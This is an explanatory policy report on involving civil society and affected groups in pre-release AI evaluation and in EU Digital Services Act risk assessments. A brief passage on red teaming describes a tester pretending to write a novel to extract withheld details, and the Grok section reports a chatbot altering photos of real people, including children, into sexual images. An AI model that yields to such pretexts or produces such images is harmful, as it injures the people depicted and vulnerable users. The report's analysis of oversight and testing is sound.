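# Civil society and affected groups in the pre-release evaluation of general-purpose AI

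## What does public involvement in pre-release AI evaluation mean?

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform many different tasks and be built into many different systems. This follows the legal definition quoted in *General-purpose AI models*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *Recital 99*, in the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, gives large generative models as the typical example, and the large language models behind chatbots are the most familiar of these. The developer is the company that builds and releases the model (EU law calls it the provider). Release means making the model available to customers or the public, which EU law calls placing it on the market.

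Pre-release evaluation is all the testing and risk analysis done before a general-purpose AI model is released. Developers' own staff and specialist contractors do much of this work. Public involvement means that civil society organisations, or people whom the model may harm, also take part. General-purpose models are hard to test because their developers, unlike the maker of a hiring tool, don't know roughly who will use them and whom they will affect. The same model may tutor schoolchildren in one product and draft insurance letters in another.

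### A release from start to finish

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that developers can use to show they meet the AI Act's duties, usefully describes the order of work. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models, but the same order would suit almost any developer and any risk. Suppose a developer is preparing a new chat model and worries that it might encourage a distressed teenager to self-harm.

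The developer starts by listing risks. Signatories of the Code do this through a structured process and then write scenarios for each risk, according to the *Code of Practice Explorer* from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. An outsider can add a risk that nobody at the company thought of or, probably more often, correct a scenario. For example, staff may imagine a teenager who announces an intention to self-harm, and a helpline worker might add that a teenager at risk could talk to the model every night for a month without ever mentioning self-harm.

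Test design comes next. The methods in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) range from structured questions to simulations and adversarial testing, and all of them require someone to turn a concern into something a test can count. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a procedure in which the evaluation team collects people's loosely worded concerns, groups them, defines each as a named property and lists signs of it that an evaluator could observe. In the paper's worked example, a rail operator wants an AI tool for screening job applicants, and the question of whether the tool shifts liability onto frontline workers becomes a property called accountability. The paper is written for organisations adopting AI tools, but developers can also define properties this way before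 a release. If young people say that a chatbot came to feel like their only confidant, a test designer can define "discourages contact with other people" and count how often the model's replies do it. The paper also separates what evaluators can infer from a model's outputs from what they can observe only in real use. Dependence that grows over months falls mostly into the second category, so pre-release tests cannot settle whether a model causes it.

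When the tests run, outsiders can write the messages, play the user or grade the replies. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the developer decides whether to release the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, although a voluntary standard for evaluators states that 20 or more are often necessary. Four days would not be enough for a charity that has to gather a group of teenagers and obtain their parents' consent. Outsiders who want to affect a test are therefore better off starting while the developer is still listing risks and designing tests, which can happen before the model is finished.

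The developer compares the results with its acceptance criteria, the levels of capability or risk it set in advance for deciding whether to release the model. Under the Code, these criteria are measurable tiers with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. For the self-harm risk, to use hypothetical figures, a developer might require that the model describe no method in any of 2,000 test conversations and point to human help in 98% of those that call for it. Test results cannot show that 98% is enough, because that is a judgement about how much risk is tolerable and for whom, and engineers have no special authority over it.

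The developer then decides whether to release the model, restrict it or go back and fix it. Outsiders could advise on this decision or, in principle, have a vote in it. The next stage is reporting. Signatories of the Code send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, before release and publish a summary where necessary, and many developers publish a "system card" with their test results. Outsiders can check whether the report records what participants said and what the developer did about it. The developer monitors the model after release, and the Future of Life Institute lists user feedback, reporting channels and community-driven evaluations among the Code's methods for doing so. Reports from people the model has harmed come at this stage, too late for the original release decision but in time for the next model's list of risks.

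### What the tests look for

A capability evaluation, such as SecureBio's assessment of Astra, measures what a model can do, especially what dangerous things it could help someone do. If a model proves very capable in biology, the developer may make it refuse certain requests so that it cannot help anyone build a weapon. A harm evaluation examines whether a model's behaviour injures, misrepresents or disadvantages people who use it or are affected by it. In the self-harm test, for example, an evaluator might send the model several hundred messages in the voice of a distressed teenager and grade each reply.

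Red teaming is a method that can serve either purpose. People or programs try to find the model's faults by making it behave badly. For example, a tester might claim to be writing a novel to try to get details that the model should withhold.

Who can help with an evaluation depends on whether it tests for capability or harm. A chemist or biologist can judge whether a model has planned a laboratory procedure correctly, but judging whether a reply would harm a frightened 15-year-old requires knowing what she meant and how she would read the answer. Researchers told NPR that evaluations often cannot accurately predict how systems will behave in the real world, and one thing laboratory testing lacks is knowledge of real users.

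### Four kinds of outsider

Policy debates tend to group everyone outside the developer under one word, usually "independent" or "third-party". According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Both concern professional evaluators, and setting standards for them or listing them doesn't give the public a part in the tests. The self-harm test could involve four quite different parties.

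A testing firm would be the **external evaluator**, a specialist body to which the developer gives access to its model. It knows how to run thousands of conversations and grade them consistently, but it may know nothing about self-harm. It also has a commercial or practical tie to the developer. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both California laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with those companies.

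A psychiatrist would be the **subject-matter expert**. She can say which replies are clinically dangerous and which warning signs the model missed. She contributes her knowledge and does not represent anyone.

A youth charity is a **civil society organisation**, a non-profit body independent of government and industry that speaks for a cause or a group. It sees patterns across many cases, has staff who can read a long test plan, and can complain in public. It will also still exist when the next model comes out. Whether it truly speaks for the young people depends on how much control they have over it.

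The young people who have self-harmed are the **affected group**, meaning people whose shared situation exposes them to a particular harm from the model, whether or not they use it. They know how they worded things at the time, and may remember which well-meant sentence made matters worse. Of the four parties, only they bear the risk.

People can belong to more than one category. The psychiatrist may have self-harmed at 16, and Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that civil society can also act as an evaluator. Problems arise when one party replaces another without anyone saying so, as when a developer hires a testing firm and describes the result as public scrutiny. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a poorly designed system of third-party assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people.

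### How much say outsiders get

Including the right people in an evaluation does little to determine how much influence they have. The classic treatment of this problem is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, defined participation as power, meaning that people participate to the extent that they help determine the result. Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation, because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" the participants. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are "tokenism", in which people may hear and speak, or even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens gain real power over decisions only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

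*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) draws on Arnstein's work and several other traditions to define a scale of four modes of participation in AI projects. The last column of the table below applies these modes to the self-harm test.

| Mode | What participants do | In the self-harm test |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences or opinions | Young people fill in a survey about which replies they would find helpful |
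| Include | Discuss options that others drew up | They go through the testing firm's draft plan and argue for changes |
| Collaborate | Create possible designs with the project team | They write scenarios and grading rules with the firm and the psychiatrist |
| Own | Shape the process and decide its outcome | They choose the question and the evaluator, and decide what counts as a pass |

Most participation in practice falls in the top row. Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research papers that reported participatory methods in AI design. Project leads chose the participants in 74 of them. Only 18 described meeting the same people more than once, and only eight let participants influence the model itself, for example its features or decision thresholds. None let participants conclude that AI was the wrong solution. One interviewee said that "participatory" often meant two hours, and argued that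 this was better than nothing. Some projects also had the substitution problem, because they relied on human or algorithmic proxies to represent the people concerned. The papers concern the design of AI systems, often for a single use, so they are at best indirect evidence about tests of general-purpose models.

Neither scale is a good way to rank projects from worst to best. Delgado and colleagues say that ownership need not be the goal of every project. Arnstein warned that neither officials nor citizens form a single bloc, and that a real ladder might have 150 rungs with less sharp distinctions between them. Her own cases also show that participation on a low rung can matter. She classes the following two cases as consultation, but only in the second did residents change a plan. In New Haven, officials held a meeting of 300 residents, which they called "participation", and asked for a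 show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic. In Denver, planners had assumed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the education programme in favour of new credit institutions.

### Influence

The Denver case suggests that influence is a better measure than the rung. From here on, influence means a traceable change in a test, a finding or a release decision that resulted from what participants said. Suppose the young people tell the testing firm that its messages are far too explicit, because they themselves only ever hinted. The firm rewrites a third of the messages, the model fails more often, and the developer postpones the release. The young people have then influenced the test, the finding and the release decision, and dated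 drafts would let anyone trace the changes. A workshop that results only in a line of thanks in the system card does not count as influence, however well it went.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) inventories 131 participatory AI projects using a somewhat looser test. A project qualifies if public documents show a mechanism through which affected people *can* influence decisions, and a usable record must name the stage, the participants, the decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. Participation looks much stronger in this inventory than in Delgado and colleagues' sample, with community-led projects the largest group at 39 and public consultations numbering six. The difference is partly due to selection, since Mushkani excluded projects without decision influence at the outset and concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work. Participation is more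 common in evaluation, where it appears in 57 of the 131 projects, than in model training, where it appears in 16.

Judging participation by the changes that can be traced to it has drawbacks. Participants who examine a good test and rightly leave it alone get no credit. If developers keep their test plans secret, participants may influence a test without leaving any public trace. A change can also make a test worse, so a traceable change shows that participation had an effect, but not that the effect was good. Traceable change is still the right place to begin, because the alternatives, counting meetings or asking organisers whether they listened, would have rated New Haven a success.

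### Two reasons to involve people

Delgado and colleagues divide the motives for participation into instrumental and normative ones. The instrumental argument is that outsiders find harms that developers miss. The normative argument is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, whether or not they find anything. Many proposals mention both arguments together, although the two call for different arrangements.

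If the aim is to find missed harms, a developer should choose people for what they know, involve them while staff are listing risks and designing tests, and stop recruiting when new participants no longer find new problems. Six well-chosen teenagers might be enough for this purpose. Participants need no power over the release. If old helpline records revealed the same failures at less cost, it would be better to use the records.

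If the aim is to give risk-bearers a say, helpline records cannot replace their participation. The affected group, rather than the developer, should have the main role in choosing its representatives. Those representatives should have a say in the developer's acceptance criteria and release decisions, and the developer should give them an answer when it overrules them. This is much more demanding, and it raises a problem that the instrumental argument avoids. A general-purpose model affects so many groups, with such different interests, that somebody has to choose which ones are represented.

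Another motive for involving the public, less often admitted, is to make the developer look legitimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) recommends borrowing public engagement processes from drug development, partly because they could increase trust in AI systems and make those systems seem more legitimate. The processes may well do this, but perceived legitimacy can rise without anyone gaining influence. Arnstein objected that hollow participation lets those in power claim to have considered all sides.

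The instrumental and normative arguments differ most on whom to involve in evaluating dangerous capabilities. If a model could help someone spread a disease, nearly everyone bears the risk and so has some claim to a say in how much of it is acceptable, but very few people know enough virology to improve the test.

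## Whom must large online platforms consult when they assess risk?

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), companies should involve affected groups when they assess risk, although its drafters had social networks, online shops and search engines in mind rather than AI models. Its heaviest duties apply to "very large" online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. These duties apply only after the European Commission, the EU's executive body, formally designates a service as very large, and they begin four months after the company is notified. The Commission had designated 28 services by the end of August 2026, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

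### From assessment to publication

Under Article 34, each designated company must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year. The Act lists four groups of risks: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being. The company must examine both how it designed the service and how people use it. A company that runs a video app, for example, must check whether users post clips that encourage self-harm and whether its recommendation system sends more of them to a teenager who paused on one.

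Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it found. The Act lists many options, including redesigning the service, testing and adapting algorithms, changing content moderation and checking users' ages, but the company chooses first among them.

Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. According to the text of the Act published by the Council of the EU, auditors should have access to all the data and premises they need, and they must keep trade secrets confidential. They can give a negative opinion, but this doesn't by itself force the company to change anything. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still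 refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that checks would push people to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. Only the Commission can fine a company in such a dispute, by up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

Under Article 42, the company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with the risk assessment, the measures taken and its response to the auditor. It must also publish information about the consultations it held, "where applicable". The company may remove material from the public versions if publishing it could reveal confidential information, create significant security weaknesses in the service, undermine public security or harm users. The regulators receive the full versions, with reasons for each removal.

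So the auditor is the only outsider guaranteed a part in this procedure, in a position much like that of the external evaluator in AI testing. The Act mentions charities and affected groups in its preamble.

### Recital 90

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of an EU law's preamble, and they explain what its articles are for. Under Recital 90, companies should test their assumptions with the groups most affected by the risks and with those most affected by the measures taken against those risks. For example, a filter that removes every mention of self-harm might protect some teenagers but silence others who are trying to ask for help. A platform that consulted only the first group would miss this harm.

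For this testing, companies "should, where appropriate," assess risks and design measures with representatives of users, representatives of groups that the service may affect, independent experts and civil society organisations. The recital lists affected groups separately from users, which matters when a service harms people who have never opened an account. Companies should also try to make consultation part of their regular method, for example through surveys, focus groups and round tables. On Delgado and colleagues' scale of participation, these would mostly count as "consult" or "include", though the recital also mentions "design methods", which could go further.

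A platform that ignored the recital's call for consultation would be hard to punish. Article 34 contains no duty to consult anyone, and a recital, as part of the preamble, cannot add one. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. The recital also uses "should", which is weaker than the "shall" of the articles, and "where appropriate" lets a company argue that consultation was unsuitable in a particular case, perhaps because a feature was confidential or the launch was urgent. The company can choose the representatives, and the recital doesn't require it to answer anything they say.

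The drafters gave the Commission a firm duty to consult, while a recital only encourages companies to do so. Article 35(3) allows the Commission to issue guidelines on reducing particular risks, and when it prepares them it "shall organise public consultations".

Recital 90 still has some legal use, because courts and regulators read recitals when they interpret articles. Article 34 requires companies to assess risk "diligently". A regulator could argue that a company was not diligent if it never spoke to the people at risk, especially if they would have told it something important. The Commission could check who took part, because the company must keep its supporting documents, including information on how it prepared the assessment, for at least three years and hand them over on request. Jóźwiak's *The DSA’s Systemic Risk Framework* describes a March 2025 workshop at which one participant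 read the Act and its supplementary rules as showing that lawmakers wanted systemic risk to be defined through inclusive, participatory processes. The report also notes that platforms' published assessments refer to public consultations only vaguely.

Official guidelines might have more effect than the recital has had. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (May 2025) found little uniformity among the first assessments, which were written without formal Commission guidance on method. Two months later the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared their own practices with them in the 2026 reports. Snapchat added risks directly related to the expectations set out in the guidelines. Similar guidelines on whom to consult and at what stage would give auditors and charities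 a definite standard for judging companies.

### The UK and the United Nations

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 divides the duties in much the same way. Services must assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, the risks to children. When Ofcom, the regulator, prepares its codes of practice, it must consult people who represent users, children and those who have suffered harm. The services themselves have no equivalent duty, so they can produce a lawful assessment without speaking to an affected group. Ofcom's guidance treats consulting users and engaging with representative groups as "enhanced" evidence. Services should consider such evidence when basic evidence, such as complaints, is not enough, and Ofcom expects it more often from large services.

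The *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, go further. Principle 18 calls for "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups" when a business assesses its effects on human rights. How much consultation is needed depends on the size of the business and the nature of its work, whereas "where appropriate" in Recital 90 leaves room for none. Under the official commentary, a business that can't consult affected people directly should consider alternatives such as credible independent experts, including human rights defenders. Recital 90 doesn't rank experts below affected groups, so a company could more easily consult the experts and leave out the affected groups.

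The commentary even says that businesses should make these assessments before major decisions such as a product launch. The principles are the most demanding of these texts for companies, but they are not law. No regulator enforces them, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring them.

### When outsiders see an assessment

If a company doesn't invite an affected group to take part, the group's next opportunity comes when the company publishes its assessment. In the first round, 19 of the 25 services then designated published their reports between 22 November and 4 December 2024, according to *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024), a guide from the research group DSA Observatory. Most of the assessments covered September 2022 to August 2023, so when the public could read them, the newest events were about 15 months old and the oldest were more than two years old.

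Some of this was confusion about a new law. Meta, AliExpress and Wikipedia published their more recent assessments from the start, and a Commission representative later said that every service was expected to do so. The reports have since become more up to date. TikTok's 2026 report includes figures for April 2025 to March 2026, which were about eight months old at the start of December. But several other services had still not published theirs by then.

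Much of the delay comes from the Act, under which companies publish their risk assessments only after an audit. The auditor can take most of a year, and the company then has another three months to publish. A charity that finds a mistake in a published assessment may be in time to correct the next one, but the company has long since acted on the flawed one.

Redactions have mattered less than many civil society groups feared. TikTok and X blacked out blocks of text in the first round, but most other companies appeared to publish in full. Albert suggests that these companies may have put transparency first, or that their reports may have been too vague to contain much worth hiding. He also notes that outsiders cannot be sure the public versions match those the regulators received. Late publication is a more serious obstacle than redaction for anyone who wants to change a decision.

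### Assessing risk before a launch

Article 34 of the Act requires a company to assess risk every year, and also before it deploys any function "likely to have a critical impact" on its systemic risks. The second duty resembles testing an AI model before release, and the reason for both is that a product is easier to change before millions of people use it.

This duty has gaps similar to those in the stages of a model release. The company makes the first judgement about whether a function is critical. It doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch, and the article sets no minimum time between the assessment and the launch. Recital 90's call for consultation "where appropriate" applies here as it does to the yearly assessment, but before a launch companies are most anxious to keep their plans from competitors. According to Albert, it was unclear at the end of 2024 whether companies would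 publish these extra assessments separately or in their annual reports. If they used the annual reports, outsiders would see a pre-launch assessment long after the launch.

The Commission first enforced the duty against TikTok. In April 2024 the company launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a rewards programme that gave users points for activities such as watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks, on the grounds that TikTok had not assessed the programme's risks beforehand, including the risk of addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. The company promised to withdraw the programme from the EU, and in August 2024 the Commission made that promise legally binding and closed the case.

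The second case, which has gone very differently, concerns Grok, an AI chatbot built into the social network X. It is the closest the Act has come to testing the release of a general-purpose AI model. X had been deploying Grok in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok undressed real people, including children, in photographs that users asked it to alter. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Many of the people pictured may never have used X, so a survey of its users would not have reached them. Organisations that support victims of image abuse could have described this risk before the launch, probably without access to confidential information.

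On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before deploying functions with a critical impact (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* lists possible breaches of Articles 34, 35 and 42, but not a failure to consult. This fits the weak legal position of Recital 90, though the Commission could still raise a failure to consult as evidence that X was not diligent.

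In early December 2026, more than ten months later, the investigation was still open. The Commission can order interim measures, accept commitments from X or find it in breach, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. In another case under the Act, the Commission has already fined X €120 million over advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and the design of the platform. The Commission rarely imposes fines. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report of December 2026, counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach and only three companies fined. Critics call the Commission hesitant, and it replies that its decisions have to withstand legal challenge. Vergnolle adds that US officials are pressing European regulators to enforce the Act less.

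TikTok Lite was probably the easier case in any event, because TikTok could easily drop a new rewards scheme in two countries, whereas X had built Grok into its main product. That is a reason to catch a risky function early, but the Commission didn't open its case on Grok until well over a year after the first deployments.

A more basic difficulty is that when a company leaves a product out of its risk assessment, nobody consults the people harmed by that product about the risk. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. She argues that they should have, because the Act covers a platform's "related systems", and Grok is either one of these or part of X itself. X's 2026 report does acknowledge that AI can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but according to Scott and Jahangir, it treats this mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere.

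### ChatGPT

What belongs in a risk assessment now matters for OpenAI too, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. By January 2027 OpenAI must comply with the extra duties, including risk assessment, mitigation and the yearly audit. Vetted researchers will also be able to request data.

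It is less certain how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Many conversations involve no web search, and a distressed teenager may confide in the chatbot without ever triggering one. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. The Commission says it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems where applicable, but it has not settled whether the chat function counts as a related system. Other companies already assess similar risks. Google's 2026 reports, for instance, added unhealthy relationships with chatbots and the use of AI by people thinking about suicide and self-harm.

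If the chat function counts, OpenAI might have to assess a new model before adding it to ChatGPT, provided the change was likely to have a critical impact. The assessment would concern ChatGPT as a service in the EU. The Act would not require an assessment of the same model when OpenAI sells it to other businesses for use in their products, unless one of those products was itself a designated service.

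Young people and the charities that work with them would have the same uncertain claim to take part in OpenAI's assessment as they have with any other platform. They might not learn what OpenAI had decided until around April 2028, when its first assessment will become public if the audit and publication take as long as they did in the first round.

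## Has consultation changed platforms' risk assessments?

Campaigners and researchers have reviewed three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. None of the main reviews identifies a case in which consulting outsiders changed an assessment. Most of the reviewers want companies to consult groups like theirs more, and they could see only what the companies published. But their findings are hard to dismiss because the organisers of the main consultation event have recorded similar complaints.

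### What reviewers found

The review covering the most years is *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, published in March 2026 by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague. ECNL reviewed the 2023, 2024 and 2025 assessments of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, focusing on risks to fundamental rights. It concluded that the platforms had not engaged meaningfully with civil society in any of the three years.

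They first objected to whom the platforms consulted. X listed a few civil society organisations in its 2025 report, but governments and law enforcement authorities dominated the process. This group is unbalanced for assessing risks to free expression, because police forces probably worry more about posts that stay up than about posts that X wrongly removes.

The platforms also revealed little of what people had told them. Facebook named the areas in which it had collected feedback, such as minors and women's safety, but did not report the main comments or how it responded. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Facebook refused any requests.

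The platforms also did not connect their general outreach to the risks they were assessing in the EU. TikTok cited its participation in RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology, without explaining what it had learned there.

Finally, the platforms did not respond to published criticism. ECNL's examples include Amnesty's research on what TikTok recommends to children and work on Facebook's recommender system by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Outsiders can check this complaint more easily than the other three because both the research and the platforms' reports are public.

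ECNL is an interested party. It judged the platforms against its own earlier recommendations, and it wrote a guide to consulting civil society about AI, the Framework for Meaningful Engagement. It also belongs to the coalition behind an earlier review, so the two reviews are not independent. But ECNL gives page numbers for most of its examples, so readers can look them up.

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) covers Google, Meta, TikTok and X. The coalition and two allied networks together had nearly 200 member organisations and academic researchers. According to the coalition, the platforms consulted none of these organisations, either while assessing risks or while writing the reports. This is better evidence than a report that doesn't mention consultation, because an organisation generally knows whether a company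 has asked for its views. The platforms may still have consulted other groups.

The dates weaken two of these complaints. The Amnesty research that ECNL links to was published in October 2025, two months after that year's assessments were due, although Amnesty had published research about the same TikTok feed in 2023. The coalition complained that no report included feedback from either of two stakeholder events. But the TikTok and X reports it cites date from 2023, so they could not have included feedback from the 2024 event.

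*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy, tests for influence more directly. The two organisations read the reports that seven services published in late 2025, this time focusing on elections and public debate. They found no traceable evidence that outsiders had influenced which risks a platform identified, how severe it rated them or what it did about them. On transparency about governance and consultation, they rated Google and LinkedIn "limited", the middle of a five-point scale, and Meta, TikTok and X "weak". These scores are only a rough guide to transparency about consultation because they also cover how openly a company describes its own staff. Google seems to have earned its rating mainly for describing its staff, while LinkedIn described its consultation comparatively well.

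All three reviews rely on public reports, and a company could have changed its assessment after a consultation without saying so. In 2025, for example, TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" but gave no substantive information about how it had reached that rating. If a charity had persuaded TikTok to raise the rating from "Low", nobody outside the company could tell. The Act doesn't require companies to report what their consultations changed. The reviews are therefore good evidence that influence is undocumented, but weaker evidence that there was none.

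### The platforms' account

Meta gave one of the more specific accounts of consultation. In its first published reports for Facebook and Instagram, it said it had increased its engagement with LGBTQIA+ groups, in the EU and worldwide, on how its content policies affect users. It mentioned hate speech, bullying and harassment in particular. In January 2025 Meta changed its policy on hateful conduct, and LGBT+ groups around the world condemned the change.

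The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group doubts that Meta ever took these groups' recommendations seriously. Meta may instead have listened, followed some of the advice for a while and then given more weight to other pressures. Consultation doesn't entitle groups to a veto, but these groups had no way to hold Meta to anything. The coalition argues that Meta should have to show what assessment led it to drop its earlier protections.

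According to the coalition, platforms say they publish so little evidence about their measures against risk because the Act does not explicitly require more and because the data is often sensitive, containing trade secrets or information that could help people abuse the service. Sensitivity may justify withholding the exact signals that a recommender system uses. It is a much less convincing reason for withholding details of consultation, since a company can usually publish a charity's recommendation and its own answer without revealing how its algorithms work. Some participants need anonymity for their safety, but a company could report their recommendations without naming them.

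### The annual forum

Many platforms cite the same event as evidence of consultation. The Global Network Initiative, which brings companies and civil society together on free expression and privacy, runs it with the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry body. The event began as a virtual meeting in May 2023, before the first assessments were due. One of the organisers recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Assessing Systemic Risk Under the Digital Services Act* that nobody had done a systemic risk assessment before and it wasn't clear what a systemic risk was.

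In June 2024 the forum brought more than 75 people to Brussels. They included civil society and academic experts and representatives of seven companies that together ran 13 designated services, according to the Global Network Initiative's *European Rights & Risks* (2024). The 2025 forum was about the same size. In April 2026 more than 90 people met in Dublin, where Google hosted and sponsored the event, with support from Meta, Bing and TikTok. The companies' money also helped pay for civil society participants' travel. The organisers did not invite regulators, so that people would speak candidly, and they barred participants from revealing who had said what.

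In this exchange, companies are meant to explain how they assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, and civil society experts to offer analysis, questions and recommendations. LIRNEasia (2024), an Asian digital policy research organisation that attended the 2024 forum, reported that participants wanted narrower questions. Participants asked companies to consult them on matters under consideration at the time and to tell them afterwards how their advice had affected decisions.

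Participants in 2024 also complained that they knew little about the assessments' content and methods. Most companies did not publish their first reports until that November, so participants were advising on documents they had never seen. The next assessments were due in August 2024, which left the companies about two months to use the advice.

The organisers publish the forum's recommendations, so companies could easily answer them. But ECNL found that many platforms mentioned the forum in their reports without explaining how they had responded.

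The organisers recorded the same frustration in the Global Network Initiative's *2026 Rights & Risks Forum Event Report* (2026), which says that civil society organisations often find they have little real influence on companies' products and policies. It adds that formal arrangements often reach a point where "advice is heard but not incorporated into practice", and that civil society experts had noticed companies consulting less over the past few years. The report carries some weight because the organisers work with the companies and have little reason to exaggerate the companies' failings. However, it summarises what participants felt, and because the speakers are anonymous, nobody can match a complaint to a company or check whether its critics were right.

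### Possible cases of influence

The change that civil society most plausibly caused is the fuller treatment of fundamental rights. Most of the first assessments that ECNL read had no separate section on the subject, but by 2025 every platform in its review except YouTube had one. In 2025 platforms also acknowledged more often that a measure against one risk can create another, as when automated moderation removes lawful posts. Civil society groups had asked for this kind of analysis since at least 2023, when ECNL and Access Now, a digital rights organisation, published recommendations on it. "Better integrating civil society input", especially on proportionality, was a theme of the June 2025 forum, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Summary Report* (2025).

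This sequence is consistent with outsiders having had some effect, but also with other explanations. The improvement began with the 2024 assessments, so the coalition's criticism of March 2025 cannot have started it. Companies may have learned from their auditors or become better at writing these reports. ECNL also found no rigorous analysis behind the new acknowledgements, so outsiders may have helped get a section added to the reports without changing any platform's judgement about its risks.

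Company pilots of the Framework for Meaningful Engagement are another possible source of evidence. ECNL developed the framework between 2022 and 2025 with SocietyInside and more than 300 individuals and groups. ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* lists three conditions for good consultation. The purpose must go beyond the developer's own interests, the process must be fair and start early enough to affect decisions, and participants must be able to see what their contributions changed.

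In 2023 and 2024 ECNL tried the guide with Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers. The pilot concerned the machine learning team whose models help Discord flag content, educate users and moderate abuse and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. According to ECNL's *From theory to practice*, charitable funders paid for ECNL's work and Discord paid only direct costs, such as travel, venues and compensation for online participants. This arrangement allows participants to be paid without making the organiser financially dependent on the company.

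The pilot is closer to pre-release evaluation than a platform's yearly report is, because it dealt with how a team builds its models. Discord's *Designing safer player spaces with AI* describes the aim as bringing a diverse range of views into how the company builds these systems. ECNL wanted to find out whether the guide could improve Discord's consultation process and to draw practical lessons for other companies, and a pilot can do both without changing any models.

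To establish that consultation had an influence, Discord would need to show, for example, that teenagers identified a form of bullying that its model missed, and that the team then changed the training data or the threshold for flagging a message. The pilots' effect on ECNL's guide is more clearly documented. *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) revises the guide, drawing on the Discord project and a second pilot.

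### Giving evidence to regulators

Civil society can also take its evidence to regulators, who have powers that forum participants lack. The European Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators work together, publishes a yearly report with the European Commission on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. Scott (2025) writes in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that regulators surveyed outside groups before publishing the first report. It records concerns from companies and civil society groups that recommender systems may promote harmful or illegal content because it holds people's attention. Outsiders' views therefore reached an official document, but the reviewers could not establish that such views had reached the platforms' assessments.

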